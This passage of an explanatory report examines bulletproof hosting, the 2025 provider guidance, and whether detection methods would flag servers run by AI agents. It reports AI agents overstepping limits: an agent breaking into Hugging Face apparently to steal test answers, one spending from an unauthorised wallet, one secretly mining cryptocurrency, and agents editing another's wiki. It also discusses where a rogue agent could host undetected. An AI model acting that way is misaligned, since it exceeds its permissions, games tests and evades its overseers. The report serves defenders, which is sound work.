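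Most of the hosts said they removed phishing pages and malware promptly once somebody reported them. They were much less willing to deal with the cause, such as a customer's outdated software, because they considered that the customer's responsibility. They also blamed low prices and the number of reports. An employee of one large company described getting a "bajillion" tickets a day.

Stivala and colleagues chose companies that varied in size and services, but 24 interviews can't establish how common any practice is. The companies had also agreed to talk about security, so they may be more careful than average. None was an admitted bulletproof host, and the questions were more about hacked websites than resellers. Still, the interviews offer an innocent explanation for much of what an outsider might take for complicity, which is that a host can hold all the evidence against a reseller and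 never look at it.

### What the 2025 guidance asks of providers

In November 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain published voluntary guidance that would require much more attention from providers. It mainly recommends that providers check new customers and filter malicious traffic.

Before renting out infrastructure, a provider should collect and check information that identifies the customer. The guidance suggests proof of identity, company details and bank details, which the customer could confirm with a payment of one cent. It also recommends having the customer send a verification code to the provider, because bulletproof hosts often use phone numbers and e-mail addresses that can receive messages but not send them. The usual method of sending the customer a code therefore doesn't stop them.

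Requiring proof of identity would probably have exposed the persona that Alrwais and colleagues invented in 2016. It would be less effective against a shell company with real papers or criminals who use a stolen identity. It would also check only the provider's direct customer, so a reseller could pass and then sell to anyone.

The guidance on filters tries to avoid harming other customers. It asks internet providers and companies that defend their own networks to:

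- keep a list of addresses, ranges and networks that are malicious with high confidence, and remove those that pass to legitimate users;
- study their normal traffic, so that unusual activity stands out;
- decide for each entry whether to block a single address, a range or a whole network, after considering who else would be affected;
- record when and why they added each filter;
- answer people who ask whether they are blocked and why, and correct mistakes.

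Internet providers should also tell customers about the filters and consider letting them opt out. They can offer stricter filters ready-made, for customers to apply themselves if they choose.

The agencies prefer this to blocking whole networks partly because a bulletproof host can get a new AS number in two to five business days and move its addresses there. They also propose an industry code of conduct, under which providers might block all the malicious ranges in a network for a fixed period, such as 90 days. The network's operator or its upstream provider would then have to confirm that the abusive customers had gone, and if nothing had changed, the block would start again. Many tenants would have left before the 90 days were up, since many of MaxiDed's leases were shorter than that. But the reseller would lose the use of the addresses for longer, and the upstream provider would have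 a reason to act.

The guidance calls for staff time that the interviewed hosts seem to lack. A host that already measures traffic to keep its servers running could use the same data to look for abuse, but someone would have to examine the data, maintain the list, review the filters and answer people who had been blocked. The hosts that Stivala and colleagues interviewed said they already had too many reports to handle, and hiring more staff would mean raising prices in a market where customers choose largely by price.

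### The cost to honest customers

Stricter checks would mostly affect people who have done nothing wrong. Someone who wants a cheap server for a hobby would have to prove their identity, and might choose a host that doesn't ask. The host would have to store the documents securely, which is hard for a small company with no security staff. Some customers, such as dissidents, also have good reasons to stay anonymous. The guidance addresses this in one sentence, which tells providers to collect the information in compliance with privacy laws. A provider that complies could still hold a large collection of identity documents that thieves would want.

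The main reply is that providers don't have to check every customer equally. A one-cent payment and a returned code cost little and don't require a passport copy. Providers could reserve more intrusive checks for riskier customers. In April 2020, a network operator advised others on the NANOG mailing list to ask for references from new customers who want a very large amount of resources, plan to send e-mail, or bring their own addresses, especially leased ones.

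Weak checks also harm honest customers when a blocklist covers their neighbours' addresses. Stricter checks would save providers some money too, since fraudulent customers create work for their staff. Spamhaus recommends verifying at least some details of everyone who signs up automatically. It warns that its tips "are not a solution", but expects them to reduce the damage and the administrative costs. Arnold argues that steadily reducing the number of companies willing to supply bulletproof hosts is one of the most effective long-term ways to disrupt them.

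Checks aimed at large orders would miss many resellers, though, including the researchers' invented company and MaxiDed's merchants. A provider could ask for proof of identity after several confirmed complaints about the same account. Most honest customers would never have to provide it, but a reseller could avoid the rule by opening a new account for every few servers or by spreading its servers across enough providers that none received many complaints.

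## Would these methods flag a server run by an AI agent?

These methods might flag a server run by an AI agent, but not because an agent runs it. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses a step, carries it out with tools such as a command line, and reads the result before choosing the next. The methods assess blocks of addresses, the resellers who hold them and the networks that announce them, but none measures who or what operates a particular server. If an agent runs a tenant's server, any flag would result from what the server does or what its neighbours do, as with any other server.

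After a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the security company Elastic observed that agents in recent incidents had relied on conventional intrusion techniques. Scanning by an agent would also look like any other scanning. In the last week of November 2026, according to kevlar-agent, four addresses at Pfcloud made 75.4% of the connections that one set of sensors recorded from 25 networks on a list of bulletproof hosts. These connections were simple sweeps across thousands of ports, and the counts would be the same whether a person, a script or an AI agent had started them.

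### Three hypothetical tenants

Nobody appears to have tested these methods on AI-run tenants, so the comparison here uses three hypothetical cases. In the first, an agent uses a server in a reseller's /27 to scan for vulnerable machines and host phishing pages. In the second, an agent uses a server with no domain name in the same block to do quiet paid work, such as writing code for clients. In the third, a group of agents splits one abusive job across servers rented directly from several ordinary clouds.

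| Method | Agent that scans and phishes | Quiet agent on one server | Agents across several clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration records | Show the reseller's block, if the provider registered it | The same | Show only the cloud companies |
| Density of listed addresses | Rises by one address | No change | Few listed addresses in any one block |
| Score for the whole network | Barely changes | No change | Barely changes |
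| Routing history | No trace | No trace | No trace |
| Honeypots | Record its scans | Record nothing | Record any servers that scan |
| 2017 classifier | Phishing sites raise the turnover of hostnames | Almost no effect | Other customers' hostnames outnumber theirs |
| BlockFinder | Visitors' traffic could help to expose the block | Too little data | Can't join blocks at different clouds |
| Domains that move together | Could link its old and new blocks | No domains to follow | Could link servers that exchange domains |
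| Repeated computer names | Could point to the reseller's template | The same | Could link servers copied from one image |
| Test purchase | Could identify the reseller | The same | No reseller to buy from |
| Upstream provider's records | Complaints, traffic and the reseller's account | The reseller's account, but no complaints | Each cloud has only part of the evidence |

These methods would be about as likely to flag the first agent as a human phisher. The third group would be about as hard to find as MaxiDed's scattered customers.

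The second agent has almost no effect on the 2017 classifier, which examines only blocks with more than ten hostnames and more than 25% of their addresses in passive DNS. Suppose passive DNS shows 30 hostnames on nine of the /27's 32 addresses, or 28%, so the block passes both filters. If the second agent then rents a tenth address, which has no domain name, passive DNS still shows nine addresses and 30 hostnames.

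The passive DNS features therefore don't change, and one quiet server won't affect the other features either. The classifier will give the block the same label as if the agent's server were switched off. If agents like this rented all 32 addresses, the block would have no hostnames and would never reach the classifier.

The quiet agent can still be blocked because of its neighbours. If the other nine tenants run phishing sites, the classifier may flag the /27, and anyone who blocks the whole range will cut off the agent too.

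### Agents that criminals ran in 2026

Four investigations describe in some detail how criminals used AI agents to run servers or attacks in 2026, with a person setting the goals in each case. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* follows a Russian-speaking criminal who used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes an operation that used Anthropic's Claude Code and an open-source agent called OpenClaw. In *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, Hunt.io and Diachenko (2026) found another open-source agent, Hermes, exploring the ministry's network. Panwar, of the security company CloudSEK, studied a Chinese-speaking thief who ran several coding agents at once.

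| Investigation | Main period covered | What the agents did | What the activity looked like from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendAI | 19 March – 21 April | Built and ran a command server for eight infected computers | Each computer contacted the server every five seconds |
| The DFIR Report | April | Debugged and improved a system for breaking into servers | Scans of millions of machines, with more than 900 break-ins |
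| Hunt.io and Diachenko | 9–13 July | Searched the ministry's machines for files and weaknesses | A command server and certificates with an unusual pattern |
| Panwar | 10–28 July | Attacked websites and cryptocurrency companies | Break-ins at 8,996 websites |

All four investigations depended on operators mistakenly leaving working files open to the public. In May 2026, TrendAI came across the exposed infrastructure of the criminal it studied. CloudSEK copied more than 142,000 files from the thief's server, including transcripts of his conversations with the agents. The sample doesn't include more careful operators, so it can't show how common AI-run servers are or what a typical one looks like.

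It is hard to say whether the methods for finding resellers would have flagged these servers. The DFIR Report withheld the address of the server it described, so outsiders can't look up the address block. Hunt.io and Diachenko published the address of the server they described, which was at a Hong Kong hosting company. Hunt.io rates that address as high risk because it hosted a controller for the spying program ShadowPad in 2025 and now runs a command server for a program called VShell. Neither reason depends on the AI agent, so a defender who blocked the address because of its rating would have stopped the agent without knowing it was there.

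The certificates were more useful. Those on the Hong Kong server shared a structure and an unusual name, and a search for both found two more servers, one in Malaysia and one in Hong Kong. Malware from the first server also contacted one of the other two, which supports the link. A settings file contained the address of a fourth machine. All four were in different companies' networks, so a count of bad addresses per block would have found at most one in each.

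In Panwar's case, an investigator could easily have accused the wrong people. The thief used two generic cloud servers for temporary work, but his files also held a key to four servers that belonged to unrelated businesses he had broken into. Another machine had relayed requests to an AI model. By 30 July it showed different services, either because the thief had closed the old ones or because the address had passed to somebody else.

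### Rebuilding in minutes

The agents mainly made the work faster. The criminal in TrendAI's investigation told his agent at 12:42 to study its notes on moving the command server, and by 12:48 it had a replacement running on a new virtual server. But the infected computers hadn't reconnected, because some of their traffic was still going to the old server. The agent found the fault, the criminal shut down the old server, and everything was working by 15:22. The whole move took two hours and forty minutes, though the criminal was taking a break for much of that time.

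Both figures are far below the 2017 classifier's average delay of 130 days. People could already replace servers quickly, as MaxiDed's customers did, but they needed some skill or had to hire someone. In this case, the instructions and code fit in three text files totaling about 5 KB. TrendAI concludes that shutting down a server still works but achieves less than before, and recommends combining it with network-level blocking and monitoring for attempts to reconnect.

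A single request from an infected computer looked much like a visit to a normal web page, and TrendAI considers the regular repetition of these requests the main clue. The dental clinic that owned the computers could have noticed the repetition, but someone studying the server's address block from outside could not. The connections also passed through Cloudflare, which relays traffic for millions of ordinary websites.

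Other reports from late 2026 fit the same pattern. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who used twelve agents against organisations in 11 countries. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports an intrusion at an internet provider in which attackers planted remote-control scripts on three servers within 13 minutes. Microsoft linked that attack to CyberStrikeAI, an automated hacking tool.

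### Recognising the agent's software

Agent software sometimes leaves a recognisable trace, and searching for such traces is the closest thing yet to a method for finding AI-run servers. The agent software Hermes, for example, has a web control panel that includes its own name in every reply. Hunt.io and Diachenko searched a month of scan data for that name and got about 5,900 results. Another search found 575 results for publicly readable files that Hermes had written. The nonprofit Shadowserver now scans the internet every day for exposed copies of 15 programs that let AI models find and attack weak systems (*Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild*, 2026).

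A trace like this can identify the software but not what it is used for. Hermes is among the most widely used open-source agents, with more than 140,000 bookmarks on GitHub. Most of the exposed panels presumably belong to people with ordinary tasks and poor security. If one in a hundred belonged to a criminal, a defender who blocked them all would be wrong 99% of the time.

Even attack software has honest users. CyberStrikeAI was made for penetration testing, in which a company pays somebody to attack its own systems and report the weaknesses. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that its maker, ThreatBook, discontinued it after criminals abused it, but independent copies are still available. Honest and criminal users also shared ISPsystem's default computer names. A match is more convincing if the same server also holds stolen data or has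 attacked somebody.

### Has an agent rented from a bulletproof host by itself?

No public report up to early December 2026 appears to document an AI agent renting from a bulletproof host without human direction. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because none of the methods records who or what placed an order. There are cases that come close in one respect or another:

- **An agent that rented a server.** Alby (2026), a bitcoin payments company, announced an agent that had created a second agent and paid for its own infrastructure in bitcoin. Alby called this an experiment, and its announcement doesn't suggest that the host tolerated abuse.
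- **Software for agents that support themselves.** Sigil, the creator of a project called automaton, describes an agent that needs no human operator and stops existing if it can't pay for its computer. This is a design goal, and doesn't show that any agent has lived on its own earnings.
- **An agent that spent money without permission.** Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that an OpenAI research model used a cryptocurrency wallet it had no authority to use. It paid fees on a test network with tokens that had little real value, and rented nothing.
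- **An agent that tried to mine cryptocurrency.** A research team affiliated with Alibaba discovered one doing this during training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). Nobody had authorised it.

In two other cases, agents used infrastructure that belonged to other people. The agent that broke into Hugging Face was taking an internal OpenAI test of hacking skills and was apparently trying to steal the answers. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agent worked from a server it had taken over. The server belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, whose own systems were not breached (Fortune, 2026). In the other case, OpenAI agents edited somebody else's wiki for about a month from late May, according to SiliconANGLE.

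Hugging Face's monitoring caught the first intrusion, and a moderator noticed the second. A search for bulletproof hosting resellers would have found neither, because no reseller was involved.

### Would a rogue agent need a bulletproof host?

One view is that an agent acting against its developers' or owner's wishes would eventually need a host that tolerates abuse. If it ran phishing sites or attacked other machines, people would complain, and a reputable provider would shut down its server. Providers that follow the 2025 guidance would also ask for proof of identity, which an agent with no human behind it doesn't have. A bulletproof seller may want only an e-mail address and a cryptocurrency payment. Some also sell the rotating IP addresses and the proxies through homes and mobile phones that Intel 471 describes.

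The agent would then face the same risks as the seller. Defenders may already block the seller's addresses, researchers may buy a server next to the agent's, and police may seize the customer database, as they did with MaxiDed. On this view, the existing methods would catch a good share of rogue agents without changes.

The opposing view is that an AI agent that earned money from ordinary work and attacked nobody would have no use for a bulletproof host, because there would be no complaints for the host to ignore. An ordinary server would be cheaper, and its address would have a better reputation. Interviews by Stivala and colleagues suggest that providers rarely look for customers who cause no trouble.

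The first view is also weaker for agents that do cause harm. Most of MaxiDed's servers at ordinary providers lasted until the lease ended, so operators could often get tolerance without paying extra. An operator who can rebuild a server in minutes has less reason to pay a host to keep it online, and the agent at Hugging Face didn't rent a server at all.

The first view seems strongest when abuse continues for a long time at a fixed address, because complaints build up and moving is inconvenient. In other cases, the host's tolerance matters less, and so do methods that look for tolerant hosts.

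### Proposals for detecting agents directly

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argue that governments and companies should make the detection of attacking agents a priority. They propose five measures:

1. agent IDs, which are lasting credentials that identify an agent and whoever is responsible for it;
2. honeypots designed to attract agents;
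3. AI systems that sort security alerts;
4. a standard format in which companies can report attacks by agents;
5. an international exchange where AI companies, cloud providers and others would pool their evidence.

An agent ID would have three parts: an identifier that others can verify cryptographically; a description of the agent, such as which model it uses, what it may do and who authorised it; and a registry that can confirm or revoke the details. The researchers would start with critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks, which could require IDs from any outside agent that contacts them.

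An agent that runs on an attacker's own copy of a model would usually have no ID. An ID also doesn't show whether someone has hijacked the agent, and the ID scheme needs wide adoption. Some existing systems, such as Cloudflare's, can confirm which organisation an agent belongs to but not which agent it is.

IDs might therefore be most useful for recognising honest agents. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents are criminal, and 80% of the honest ones carry an ID but none of the criminal ones do. Then 1,980 honest agents and 100 criminal ones have no ID, so an agent without an ID has a 4.8% chance of being criminal, compared with 1% for all agents. This would help an investigator decide where to look first, but if every agent without an ID were blocked, about 95% of those blocked would be honest.

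The evidence for AI systems that sort alerts is better, though it comes mostly from one case. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits such a system with spotting a break-in at the company. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. Commercial AI models would not process the attack data because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company ran an openly available model on its own machines. This kind of system protects the network under attack and doesn't search for the attacker's host.

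Unlike hosting providers, AI companies can see what customers ask their models to do. In September 2025, Anthropic detected what it judged to be a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, with agents doing 80–90% of the work. Anthropic could detect this because the operation ran on one company's agent. Panwar's thief divided his work between agents from different developers and also ran his own relay to an openly available model, so any one company could have seen only part of it. This is the main argument for the proposed exchange.

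Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a modelling study in which modest improvements in detection sharply reduced attackers' chances of success. This result is a reason to try the proposals, but it doesn't show that any of them works. They also acknowledge that almost nothing is known about the patterns attacking agents leave on a network, and they expect those patterns to change quickly as models and software change. Honeypot operators could start to study these patterns by recording which visitors seem to be agents, and Shadowserver has begun similar work.

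A hosting provider could also notice a server's steady connections to an AI company. rentierdigital.xyz's *Running an AI agent 24/7 on a $5 VPS* explains that an agent on a cheap server usually leaves the heavy computation to such a company. But a shop's customer-service chatbot would make similar connections, and an agent running a small model on its own server, which takes a machine costing $20 to $30 a month, would make none. The connections might help a provider estimate how many of its customers use AI, but they are poor evidence of abuse.

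### Harmless agents that look like abuse

Agents with innocent tasks can behave much like abusive customers. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent whose owner asked it in May 2026 to scan a hobbyists' network. The agent rented five servers from Amazon, each with 48 virtual processors, though one server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. The bill reached $6,531 within 24 hours, and Amazon later reduced it to $1,894. A provider that saw a sudden order for five large machines, followed by scanning, could reasonably suspect a stolen account.

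An ordinary agent on a $5 server might also cause confusion by checking a web address every minute for new work. TrendAI advises defenders to watch for machines that contact a server at regular intervals, and a simple rule based on this would catch both the agent and a computer in a botnet. TrendAI's other clues, such as a program running from an unusual folder, would help tell them apart, but only the machine's owner can check those.

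The 2017 classifier could make a similar mistake. Suppose a web designer's agent publishes each draft of a website under a new hostname and deletes that hostname a day later. Passive DNS would show dozens of short-lived names on one address, which the classifier counts as a sign of abuse. A few customers like this could lead the classifier to flag a small address block, especially if the block's WHOIS record is new.

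Nobody knows how often these methods would wrongly flag a server run by an AI agent. The classifier learned to recognize legitimate blocks from data collected in 2015 and 2016, before people used AI agents to run servers. Its 1.6% false positive rate in cross-validation is therefore weak evidence of how often it would flag a block full of legitimate agents in 2026. Measuring that rate would require new examples of clean blocks, including some that agents use heavily.

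Providers, unlike outside investigators, can simply contact the customer before shutting anything down. The owner of the agent that rented five large servers from Amazon would probably have welcomed a call.
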